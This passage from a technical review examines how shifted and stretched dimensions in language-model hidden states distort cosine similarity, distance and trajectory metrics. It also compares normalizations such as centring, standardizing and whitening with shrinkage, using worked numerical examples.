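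Two of the other distance results need caution. For XLNet and RoBERTa, the paper's distance table has the same values as its cosine table in every layer, so the distances need to be recalculated to test its claim that distance in XLNet reflects a single dimension. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the explained variance fell from 99% after deleting one dimension to 0.2% after deleting several. But the sample included the first token of each 128-token input, and first tokens carry massive activations in GPT-2. Only about 1.6% of pairs include a first token, but their distances are so large that they could produce this drop alone.

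### What a shift does and what a stretch does

Suppose that one dimension has the constant value $m$ and that $x$ and $y$ are the remaining parts of two hidden states. As with the offset added to the three-point path, distances and path measures stay the same, but the cosine changes. If $m$ is much larger than the lengths of $x$ and $y$,

$$\cos \approx 1 - \frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2m^2}$$

The cosine then measures distance instead of comparing directions, with all its values compressed into a narrow range just below 1. Timkey and van Schijndel say that a large constant dimension raises every cosine but leaves the other dimensions to determine the differences. That is correct, but the ranking of pairs can still change, because two states can point the same way in those other dimensions and lie far apart. This could explain part of the BERT result.

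A dimension with high variance affects every measure. For two independent tokens, the expected squared distance is twice the sum of the variances:

$$E\,\|a-b\|^2 = 2\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

A dimension's share of the total variance is also its share of the average squared distance between independently drawn hidden states. Steps between successive tokens need a separate calculation because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If a dimension has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and its values at successive tokens have correlation $\rho_i$, it contributes $2\sigma_i^2(1-\rho_i)$ to the average squared step. A dimension with no correlation therefore contributes 100 times as much as one with the same variance and a correlation of 0.99.

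A dimension that jumps at every comma can dominate path length and turning angles. A dimension that drifts slowly through the text hardly affects the steps, but it can dominate the straight line from start to end and so raise the directness. Timkey and van Schijndel found that full stops and the first position are among the things rogue dimensions respond to most strongly.

Squaring differences gives large ones more weight. Suppose two states differ by 50 in one dimension and by ordinary amounts in 4,095 others, where each of those others has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tokens. The one dimension supplies about 77% of the squared Euclidean distance but only 3.5% of the sum of absolute differences. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that measures based on ranks or absolute differences beat cosine on text encoders whose vectors crowd together.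 As a quick check, an analyst can rank the same pairs by Euclidean distance and by the sum of absolute differences. If the rankings are very different, a few dimensions may be dominating the Euclidean distance.

### Whether the model depends on these dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate the cosine also matter most to the model. They set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a dimension's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected the output more than other dimensions did, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

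This result does not apply to massive activations in the middle layers, since setting them to zero makes LLaMA2-7B stop working. Researchers need to test whether a dimension matters in the specific model and layer they are studying.

A search for outlier features does not show which dimensions dominate similarity and distance either. The definition by Dettmers and colleagues uses magnitude, with a threshold of 6.0, so it treats a dimension fixed at 7 the same as one that switches between 7 and −7. The fixed dimension adds nothing to any step, while the other changes by 14 at each switch. Outlier features can still make up a large share of a hidden state's squared length. LLaMA2-7B has 10 of them, and at a token where all 10 exceed the threshold, they add at least 360. The other 4,086 dimensions together add about as much if they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3.

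### Why average cosine is a poor measure of isotropy

The position of the cloud largely determines the average cosine. This is easiest to see from the mean-norm ratio, which *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses beside the average cosine:

$$\text{MNR} = \frac{\text{length of the mean state}}{\text{mean length of the states}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the states share a strong common direction. When all states have the same length, the average cosine over many pairs is the square of this ratio. In the XLNet example, the ratio is 0.993 and its square is 0.986. The paper calls the two measures complementary, but they can give different information only if the states differ in length.

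The average cosine also misses a stretched cloud if the cloud is centred at the origin. Suppose one dimension is 50 at half of the tokens and −50 at the other half, and the rest of each state has a length of 19. Two tokens then have a cosine of about 0.87 if their signs in that dimension match and about −0.87 if they differ. The average is 0, which would suggest perfect isotropy, although one dimension determines every comparison and holds 87% of the variance.

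Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define a cloud of points as isotropic if its variance is equal in all directions, wherever its centre is. They ran six tests on artificial clouds, and the average cosine passed only the one that required the score to stay the same when they rotated the cloud. It failed when they moved the centre of a perfectly round cloud and when they increased the number of dimensions in use.

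Their alternative, IsoScore, starts with PCA and takes the variance $\lambda_j$ along each of the $n$ principal directions. The published formula has several steps, but it simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

$PR$ is the participation ratio, a common estimate of how many directions a cloud uses. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $n$ if every direction has the same variance, so IsoScore runs from 0 to 1. If dimension 667 of the XLNet example is constant and the others vary equally and independently, IsoScore is 0.999, which indicates almost perfect isotropy, but the average cosine is 0.986, which indicates extreme anisotropy. They differ because IsoScore depends only on how the variance is spread, while the average cosine also depends on the cloud's mean.

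On real text, Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, and the scores did not fall significantly from early to late layers. This suggests that the rise in average cosine similarity that Ethayarajh measured comes more from the mean vector moving away from the origin than from the vectors varying in fewer directions.

IsoScore has limits of its own. It ignores the shift by design, so a high score does not make cosine safe. It also gives no indication of which dimension is responsible. And because it squares the variances, it responds strongly to one large direction. Suppose that one of 4,096 directions holds 9% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. Three common measures of effective dimension then differ widely:

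- The participation ratio is 120.
- The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, is about 2,620.
- The number of principal components needed for 98% of the variance is 4,006.

A paper that reports an "effective dimension" therefore has to specify the formula.

The participation ratio and IsoScore also depend on the number of tokens. For $N$ independent points from a perfectly round cloud in $n$ dimensions, the participation ratio is about $n/(1 + n/N)$. With 500 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 446, and IsoScore is 0.11 instead of 1. Successive tokens of one answer resemble each other, which usually lowers both values further. Rudman and colleagues recommend a sample orders of magnitude larger than the number of dimensions. An average cosine needs far fewer samples. With 1,000 independent pairs, its standard error is at most about 0.03.

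### Current models

Holmström and colleagues measured both kinds of anisotropy in 21 models from five families. At the layers they examined most closely, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The models differed much more in how their variance was spread across dimensions. Two principal components captured 98% of the variance in BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B, as in Qwen3-8B, while XGLM-4.5B required 1,702. The software never reports fewer than 2, so one may have been enough in some models.

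This matters for any method that keeps only the leading components. One such method compares languages inside a model by fitting a Gaussian to each language's tokens and counting the tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. In Qwen3-8B, 90% of tokens did, which looks like strong sharing between languages.

Holmström and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the language of a sentence. At the layers with high counts, classifiers that used the leading components did no better than chance, while those that used the discarded components were right 96–99% of the time. The hidden states still differed by language, but in directions that the method had discarded. An analyst who reduces a trajectory to a few components before measuring it risks losing such differences too.

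Extreme tokens may have contributed to these results. Qwen3 models have no start marker, so the first word of each sentence can have the massive values. If a single dimension had a value of 3,000 at one token in 30, its variance would be about 290,000, while all the ordinary variance in a model like LLaMA2-7B totals about 360. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show whether two components still suffice.

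Another metric in the paper, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also shows why shift and stretch need separate treatment. CKA compares the pattern of distances in two sets of states. Holmström and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the direction that all states share, but their formula subtracts the mean first, so a constant shift cannot be the cause. A few directions with high variance are a more likely cause.

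*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found a similar division between model families. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of components explained at least 90% of the variance. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number needed declined gradually. The largest values were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

This contrast may partly reflect the choice of tokens, because the study recorded only selected words within sentences. Llama and Gemma place a start marker before the text. This marker attracts the massive values but is never one of the selected words. The other three collapsing families normally use no such marker, so a selected word at the start of a sentence can be extreme. A low maximum among the selected words therefore does not rule out massive activations elsewhere in the model.

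Individual dimensions seem to dominate less in the final layer. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the dimension with the highest variance accounted for about 9% of the total (range 1% to 17%), and the top five together accounted for about 19%. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 9% is about 370 times an equal share, yet deleting that dimension would shorten a typical distance by only about 5%. Capping the values of the top five dimensions at three standard deviations did not change how Chakraborty and colleagues' models ranked by effective dimension.

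These figures do not apply to other layers. In the middle layers of all eight models, the participation ratio and the effective rank fell to the bottom of their range, which means roughly one direction accounted for nearly all the variance.

### Why hidden states are anisotropic

Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because they use one word for a shift and for a stretch. Holmström and colleagues and Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, describe several explanations:

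- Training to predict words, with the same vectors used for input and output, pushes the word vectors together. Rare words may play a large part.
- All vectors share a common shift, and the cloud is closer to isotropic once the mean is gone. Rudman and colleagues object that the score behind this claim comes out near 1 for any cloud centred on the origin.
- Self-attention produces anisotropy by itself, whatever the training objective.
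- Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, produces it during training.

Bernas and colleagues add an explanation based on word frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent words moved less during later training than those of rare words (the correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5). They argue that this pattern hides the curved parts of the space, so that training strengthens a few flat directions. The weight updates did favour such directions over control directions, which supports the explanation but doesn't establish that this process causes the finished model's anisotropy.

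A result from Mamba, a language model without attention, suggests that self-attention is not the only cause of anisotropy. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated subjects and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between Mamba's final internal states. Averaging each sentence's token outputs instead gave 0.453. The comparison is indirect, because Mamba's internal state is a running memory, not the counterpart of a transformer's residual stream.

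Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models that Holmström and colleagues tested, and they were also the best at applying English training to other languages. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that a fully isotropic space is not always compatible with clusters, which a model may need to tell categories apart. The analyst's narrower concern is whether the chosen measure still reflects more than a few dimensions.

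### Diagnosing a set of hidden states

The analyst should run the diagnostics separately for each layer, on many texts, with and without the flagged tokens. For trajectory work, it also helps to calculate each dimension's share of the variance in the steps, because a dimension can account for much of the variance in the hidden states but little of the variance in the steps, or the reverse.

The table shows the results of each diagnostic on two artificial clouds. Both have 767 independent dimensions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.77, plus one large dimension. In the shifted cloud, that dimension is always 180. In the stretched cloud, it is 180 at half of the tokens and −180 at the other half. The cosine shares use absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel in the stretched cloud.

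| Diagnostic | Calculation | Shifted cloud | Stretched cloud | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean norm against spread | Length of the mean state divided by the mean length | 0.99 | 0 | Near 1, a shift inflates every cosine |
| Average cosine | Mean over random pairs | 0.99 | 0 | Much the same as the row above |
| Largest cosine share | A dimension's mean absolute contribution divided by the sum over all dimensions | 99% | 99% | Which dimension controls cosine, but not why |
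| Largest variance share | A dimension's variance divided by the total | 0.13% | 98.6% | Which dimension controls distance |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$ | 767 | 1.03 | Whether a few directions hold most of the variance, even if no single coordinate does |
| Components for 98% of variance | Count from PCA | 752 | 1 | How much a reduction to a few components would discard |

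## Choosing a normalization: centring, rescaling and whitening

The diagnostics show whether a shift, a stretch or both dominate a set of hidden states. A normalization is a rule for changing every state before measurement, usually to reduce that dominance. Leaving the states unchanged is also a choice, because raw Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the dimensions that vary most, and these may have little to do with the question being studied.

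In the formulas below, $h$ is a hidden state, $h_i$ is its value in dimension $i$, $\mu$ is the mean state and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of dimension $i$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of every dimension and the covariance of every pair of dimensions. The analyst estimates $\mu$, $\sigma_i$ and $\Sigma$ from a reference set of states, and the choice of set can matter as much as the formula.

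### Subtracting a mean

$$h' = h - \mu$$

Centring removes a constant offset shared by all states, on the assumption that the offset is irrelevant to the question being studied. This corrects the distortion that the offset causes in cosine similarity. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in the small model Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002. Centring does not change distances, steps, turning angles or directness along a token path.

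Centring layer by layer can change the shape of a layer path. Each layer has its own mean, so centring subtracts the average step between two consecutive layers from the path's step between them.

Centring can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's vectors for 169 combinations of demographic traits, such as age and political party, with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but the correlation fell within each of the three types of combination tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. Only comparisons within a type mattered for the paper's purpose, so it kept the raw vectors. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which tried to predict similarities between hidden states from models' word associations, centring raised the average best-layer $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) only slightly, from 0.665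 to 0.691.

### Scaling each state to unit length

$$h' = \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

After states $a$ and $b$ are scaled to unit length, giving $a'$ and $b'$, distance and cosine rank pairs identically, since $\|a'-b'\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. Scaling this way assumes that length carries no information of interest, which is often reasonable because each block of the model works on a rescaled copy of the state anyway.

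Scaling hidden states to unit length can keep differences in vector length from dominating a projection. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token for 85 statements in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 12, the first principal component accounted for 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the state, so a plot of that layer would mostly have shown vector length. After scaling to unit length, the first component accounted for 26.1%.

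Scaling to unit length does not remove a rogue dimension. In the XLNet example, dimension 667 supplies 98.6% of the squared length both before and after scaling. Scaling also bends straight paths. The points $(-10, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$ lie on a line, but after scaling, the path through them turns by 84°. Centring before scaling removes a constant rogue value, but it leaves states close to the mean with almost no length, so their directions may be mostly noise.

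A gentler rescaling divides all states at one layer by a single number, which preserves every angle and every ratio of distances within the layer. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) rescales centred states this way when fitting one set of axes to layer paths in Pythia-160M, because states grow longer with depth and the longest ones could otherwise determine the axes.

### Standardizing each dimension

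$$h'_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardizing gives every dimension the same variance. It works well when the hidden states are stretched along individual dimensions, and it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, which can be estimated well from a few thousand tokens. However, a difference of one standard deviation then counts as equally important in every dimension, so standardizing magnifies small differences in dimensions that barely vary.

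*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) points out that standardizing leaves the correlations between dimensions in place. The result also depends on the coordinate axes. Suppose that 1,000 dimensions each have a variance of 1, and that another source of variation adds a total variance of 1,000, spread equally across them. Each dimension then has a variance of 2, so none stands out. Standardizing divides them all by the same number, and the shared direction still holds half of the total variance.

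### Clipping extreme dimensions

$$h'_i = \min\bigl(\max(h_i,\ \mu_i - c\,\sigma_i),\ \mu_i + c\,\sigma_i\bigr)$$

Clipping, here with $c = 3$, leaves values within the limits unchanged and replaces any value beyond them with the nearest limit. This is reasonable if the values beyond the limits are rare artefacts, but a path that really does move past a limit will appear to stand still in that dimension until it returns.

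Clipping at three standard deviations does little to a dimension that is large all the time. In any distribution, at most one value in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so clipping leaves the rest unchanged. A dimension that switches equally often between 180 and −180 has a standard deviation of 180, so none of its values reach the limit. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their models kept the same order by effective dimension after this clipping, but the test is weaker than it appears because clipping may have left most of the influence of the top dimensions in place.

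Spikes also inflate $\sigma_i$, which raises the limit applied to them. In the earlier example of a value of 2,600 at one token in a thousand, the upper limit is about 249, still hundreds of times an ordinary value. The analyst should therefore estimate $\sigma_i$ without the flagged tokens.

### Removing the top principal components

$$h' = (h-\mu) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j\,\bigl(u_j \cdot (h-\mu)\bigr)$$

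Here $u_1, \ldots, u_k$ are the directions of greatest variance. Unlike standardizing, removing them works on a stretch in any direction. Removing them is justified only if they contain nothing relevant, and it is irreversible because two states that differ only along a removed direction become identical. The right $k$ also varies between models.

*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) compared several treatments of XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on the task of finding each sentence's translation by cosine similarity.

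| Treatment of XLM-R's sentence vectors | Correct translations found |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| Set dimension 588 to zero | 53.0% |
| Set 18 large dimensions to zero | 60.1% |
| Remove the top 12 components within each cluster | 69.0% |
| Full whitening | 70.0% |

Dimension 588 accounted for 0.77 of an average cosine of 0.92, yet removing it gained less than three points. A dimension's share of the average cosine is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

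The cluster method can create jumps in a trajectory that the original path lacks. It groups the states, then subtracts a different mean and removes different directions in each group, so the transformation changes between two tokens when the path crosses from one group to another.

### Full whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations. The version known as ZCA uses

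$$h' = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu), \qquad \Sigma^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal directions and $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_j$. The calculation subtracts the mean, rotates the state onto the principal directions, divides each component by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ and rotates back. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, chose it because, of all whitening transformations, it moves the vectors least on average.

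Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, leave out the final rotation. Rotations do not affect lengths or angles, so the two versions give identical distances, cosines and turning angles. ZCA's closeness to the original matters only to an analyst who wants to look at individual coordinates afterwards. In both versions the distance between two states is

$$\|a'-b'\|^2 = \sum_j \frac{\bigl(u_j \cdot (a-b)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

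Whitening makes the strong assumption that directions in which states barely differ matter as much as those in which they differ widely. If a direction has a ten-thousandth of the average variance, whitening enlarges it a hundredfold relative to an average one, and the enlarged differences may be rounding error. Holstege and colleagues warn that whitening inflates uninformative directions in this way when the covariance matrix is nearly singular. Measuring effective dimension after whitening is also meaningless, because whitening fixes the result by giving every direction the same variance.

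### Comparing ranks

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value in a state by its rank among that state's $n$ values, then correlates the ranks of two states. However extreme a value is, its rank cannot exceed $n$, as *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) notes. The limit is easy to calculate. One dimension can contribute at most

$$\frac{3(n-1)}{n(n+1)} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

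to the correlation. With XLNet's 768 dimensions that is 0.004, whereas one dimension supplied nearly all of XLNet's average cosine.

Ranks ignore the size of differences, so they can't give a path length. They also don't remove a shift across many dimensions, so if every state has the same pattern of high and low means, all the rankings look alike. Subtracting the mean first solves this. Standardizing first changes the ranks again, because it alters which dimensions are large relative to the others.

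In *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark for audio models, rank correlation worked best on the pooled outputs of the transformers Whisper and CLAP. Cosine and Euclidean distance were competitive for two models whose features were closer to isotropic.

### Four states under different normalizations

Let four successive tokens have the states

$$A=(1,1,100),\quad B=(-2,-2,102),\quad C=(1,0,120),\quad D=(3,3,110)$$

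The third dimension is the rogue one. In a reference corpus, the mean is $(0,0,100)$ and the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 20. The first two dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both.

| Normalization | A to B | A to C | A to D | Nearest to A | Turn at B | Turn at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.69 | 20.02 | 10.39 | B | 76° | 149° |
| Subtract the mean | 4.69 | 20.02 | 10.39 | B | 76° | 149° |
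| Clip at 3 standard deviations | 4.69 | 20.02 | 10.39 | B | 76° | 149° |
| Unit length | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.024 | C | 170° | 20° |
| Subtract the mean, then unit length | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.10 | D | 136° | 39° |
| Standardize | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.87 | C | 161° | 31° |
| Remove the top component | 4.24 | 1.00 | 2.83 | C | 169° | 23° |
| Whiten with the reference covariance | 3.08 | 2.50 | 2.11 | D | 136° | 85° |
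| Whiten with the covariance of these four states | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | All tied | 120° | 120° |

Each of the three other states is the nearest neighbour of A under some normalization. In the raw data, the nearest neighbour is B, but only because A and B have almost the same value in the rogue dimension. In the other two dimensions, they lie on opposite sides of the origin. The turning angles also depend on the normalization. The raw path bends more sharply at C than at B, but it bends more sharply at B after scaling the states to unit length, standardizing, removing the top component or whitening with the reference covariance.

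Standardizing and whitening give different results for C and D because the first two dimensions are correlated. A and D differ by the same amount in both dimensions, which usually vary together, so whitening makes the difference small. A and C differ in only one of them, which is unusual, so whitening enlarges the difference. Whether the enlarged difference is meaningful or just noise depends on what this unusual direction contains, which can't be determined from the geometry alone.

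Rank correlation is missing from the table because three dimensions allow too few orderings for a useful comparison.

### Why a trajectory should not supply its own statistics

The ties in the last row are not a coincidence. Suppose a path has $N$ states in a space of $n$ dimensions, with $N \le n+1$, and the centred states have the full rank of $N-1$. Write them as the rows of a matrix $X = USV^\top$, its singular value decomposition. Whitening with the path's own covariance replaces every non-zero singular value by $\sqrt{N-1}$. The products between the whitened states, the rows of $Z$, are then

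$$ZZ^\top = (N-1)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Nothing about the text is left in this formula. Every pair of states lies $\sqrt{2(N-1)}$ apart, every turning angle is 120° and the directness is $1/(N-1)$.

An answer of 500 tokens in 4,096 dimensions meets the condition. Its covariance matrix has at least 3,597 directions of zero variance, so it has no inverse. Software can skip those directions, but the resulting distances and angles would be the same for a proof, a poem or random numbers.

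Simpler normalizations lose less, but they can still remove the effect being studied. Subtracting each path's own mean centres every path at the origin, so a difference in position between two topics disappears. If a state drifts steadily along one dimension, dividing by the path's own standard deviation makes the total drift about 3.46 ($\sqrt{12}$), whether it was originally 1 or 1,000. A large drift is likely to be the path's top principal component, so removing that component removes the drift.

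Pooling all the paths in an experiment avoids the singular covariance matrix if there are enough tokens, but whitening can still shrink the difference the experiment was designed to detect. If correct and incorrect answers lie far apart, the gap between them adds to the pooled variance in that direction, and whitening scales that direction down.

### Fitting to a separate corpus

The remedy is to estimate the statistics once, on other texts, and apply them unchanged to every trajectory. Ono and colleagues fitted their whitening to 100,000 samples from the WikiText-103 corpus and reused it for all their tests. For a token path, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) similarly standardizes each token's vector with the statistics from the step that estimated the plotting axes. Hämmerl and colleagues instead fitted each transformation to the test sentences, but mention external data as an alternative.

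The reference texts should have the same format as the trajectories, including any chat template, and be about as long. In *Fusion Embedding* (2026), text vectors from a language model had an average cosine of 0.946 when the model received bare captions, and 0.61 to 0.64 when it received its native input format. Standardizing raised the share of searches with a correct match in the top ten from 0.475 to 0.590 for bare captions, but only from 0.593 to 0.626 for the native format. Here, switching to the native format helped about as much as standardizing the vectors from bare captions.

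A normalization needs to be fitted separately at each layer because the mean of the hidden states can change greatly with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the states of each token type and measured how far the centre of these averages lies from the origin. The distance grew from 35 to 379 over GPT-2's layers, and from 25 to 424 over Gemma-2's. The mean of a dimension that stays rogue across layers can also change sign. Hämmerl and colleagues found an average of −15.2 for XLM-R's dimension 588 at layer 8 and 17.9 at the final layer, though on different texts. Subtracting the layer 8 mean at the final layer would nearly double the offset in that dimension.

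The analyst should also leave flagged tokens out of the fit, because otherwise a handful of start tokens can determine both the largest variance and its direction.

### How much data whitening needs

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions contains about 8.4 million different numbers. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory implies that estimates from $N$ independent states in $n$ dimensions range from about $(1-\sqrt{n/N})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{n/N})^2$. For 4,096 dimensions, the range is 0.13 to 2.69 with 10,000 tokens and 0.64 to 1.45 with 100,000. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so real errors are likely to be larger.

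Shrinkage reduces these errors by pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The usual form, which *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) sets out for the Ledoit–Wolf method, amounts to

$$\Sigma^* = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, m\, I$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance, $m$ is the average variance per dimension and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The method estimates $\alpha$ from the data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes another way of choosing it, Oracle Approximating Shrinkage. Every variance is now at least $\alpha m$, so the inverse exists. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, whitening can enlarge no direction more than 3.2 times.

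A rogue dimension also interferes with shrinkage, because it inflates the average variance $m$. In the stretched cloud, 767 dimensions are ordinary and one switches between 180 and −180, so $m$ is about 43, although an ordinary dimension has a variance of only 0.59. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rogue dimension still has nine times the variance of an ordinary one after whitening. Standardizing the dimensions before shrinking avoids this.

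Holstege and colleagues use a nonlinear version that adjusts each $\lambda_j$ separately. If a larger sample from the same source exists, the analyst can blend its covariance with that of the small sample. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) does this for IsoScore. On artificial data in 768 dimensions, blending made the score far more stable, even with 700 points.

Shrinkage corrects estimation errors, but it doesn't show whether a high-variance direction is a nuisance or the signal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which tests a detector of unfamiliar inputs, reports that whitening works poorly when the useful signal lies mainly in the high-variance directions, and that shrinkage can only partly correct this.

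### Does normalizing bring out meaning?

The best evidence for normalization comes from human judgments of sentence similarity. Huang and colleagues found that whitening raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings on seven datasets from 0.630 to 0.678 for BERT and from 0.595 to 0.677 for RoBERTa. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing also improved agreement with human ratings.

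Huang and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but on the SICK dataset agreement with human ratings fell in all four models, for BERT from 0.638 to 0.603. For LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, the average barely changed. Hämmerl and colleagues found that whitening a version of XLM-R trained on sentence similarity improved its search for translations from 85.2% to 87.4%, but lowered its agreement with human ratings on all four test sets. Whitening seems to help most where training has not already arranged the vectors by similarity. The hidden states of a text-generating model are closer to that case, but these tests used sentence vectors from older encoders, not token trajectories.

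Ono and colleagues applied whitening to tests of social bias that rely on cosine similarity. Whitening changed whether results were statistically significant in over 30% of 70 cases, and it made effects larger in some tests and smaller in others. The choice of normalization can therefore change a conclusion, but these differences alone don't show whether the results with or without whitening are right.

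Holstege and colleagues studied linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The usual penalty on large weights lets a probe use high-variance directions with little penalty. In their artificial data, one high-variance feature matched the label in 90% of training cases but did not help predict it in the test data. Whitening made the probe almost perfect when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it also helped on standard benchmarks built around misleading features. All of these tests favour whitening because the easy feature is the wrong one. Holstege and colleagues also cite an earlier result that whitening can hurt generalization because it discards information about variances.

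Rudman and Eickhoff provide the main evidence that anisotropy can be useful. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks and added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized isotropy across all layers:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^*)$$

IsoScore* is IsoScore computed with the blended covariance. A negative $w$ pushes the model towards more anisotropy, and models trained this way beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, while pushing towards isotropy tended to lower performance. Most of the gains were below one percentage point, and some may have come from tuning the method's extra settings. The experiment also changed how the models learned, whereas whitening saved vectors doesn't change the model and loses no information if the covariance is invertible. The result is therefore a reason not to treat high-variance directions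 as useless, but only weak evidence against whitening as a step in measurement.

Only one of these whitening studies concerns trajectories. In *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) took lists of words or properties that people had produced and embedded each list again after every new item, so that "cat" gave one point on a path and "cat dog" gave the next. They measured step sizes, changes between steps and distance from the centre, then repeated the analysis after ZCA whitening. The metrics were nearly identical with and without whitening on two datasets with about 20 items per list. On two datasets with about five items per list, whitening changed the metrics slightly, in no consistent direction.

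This is reassuring for that kind of data, but it is weak evidence about hidden states in the middle layers of a language model. The vectors came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a model built to place similar texts close together, which may have had few rogue dimensions to correct. The study's most stable metric, which Toro-Hernández and colleagues call entropy, is less informative than it seems. It splits each path's steps into large and small at their median, so about half always fall on each side and the result depends almost entirely on the number of steps. It would agree across models and change little under whitening whatever the vectors were. Distance from the centre agreed least across embedding models, which Toro-Hernández and colleagues attribute to anisotropy and rogue dimensions.

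### Matching the normalization to the question

None of these rules accounts for how the model uses each dimension, as distances based on the model's output are meant to do. Until such a distance is available, the choice of normalization should depend on the research question.

Cosines between states require subtracting a reference mean first. Turning angles don't require this, but the dimensions should be standardized if one or two of them hold much of the variance in the steps. The analyst can check the result by repeating the measurement without those dimensions, and again after whitening with shrinkage. If only the whitened version differs, the low-variance directions give a different result from the rest, and the analyst should report that instead of picking one version.

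To study magnitude, such as whether harder problems produce longer steps, analysts should use raw states or divide the states in each layer by a single constant. Scaling to unit length removes the magnitude being studied, and standardizing or whitening redefines it. Analysts should also report what share of the squared step length comes from the top five dimensions, and whether the difference between groups remains when those dimensions are removed.

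Standardized distance with reference statistics is a reasonable default for finding neighbours. The table of four states shows that a state's nearest neighbour can change with the normalization, so it is useful to check how many of each state's ten nearest neighbours stay the same under raw distance, whitening with shrinkage and rank correlation. If few do, the neighbourhoods depend largely on the normalization.

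To measure effective dimension, the analyst should subtract the mean without rescaling or whitening. The analyst should then repeat the calculation without the highest-variance dimensions, and use the same number of tokens in every group both times. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked their models by participation ratio and found that the ranking from 10 prompts was unrelated to the ranking from 1,000 (a rank correlation of 0.05), while the ranking from 100 was almost the same. Repeating the calculation on half of the texts shows whether the sample is large enough.

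## Measuring distance by the model's output

An analyst can call two hidden states close if they lead to similar predictions, rather than normalize the states by their spread. The main argument for this is that Euclidean distance depends on a choice of coordinates that need not affect the model's behaviour.

### One model, two sets of coordinates

A toy model with two-dimensional states, three output tokens and no normalization shows the problem. Each token has an unembedding vector: (1, 2) for "yes", (1, 0) for "maybe" and (1.02, −2) for "no". A token's logit $z_i$ is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the state. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

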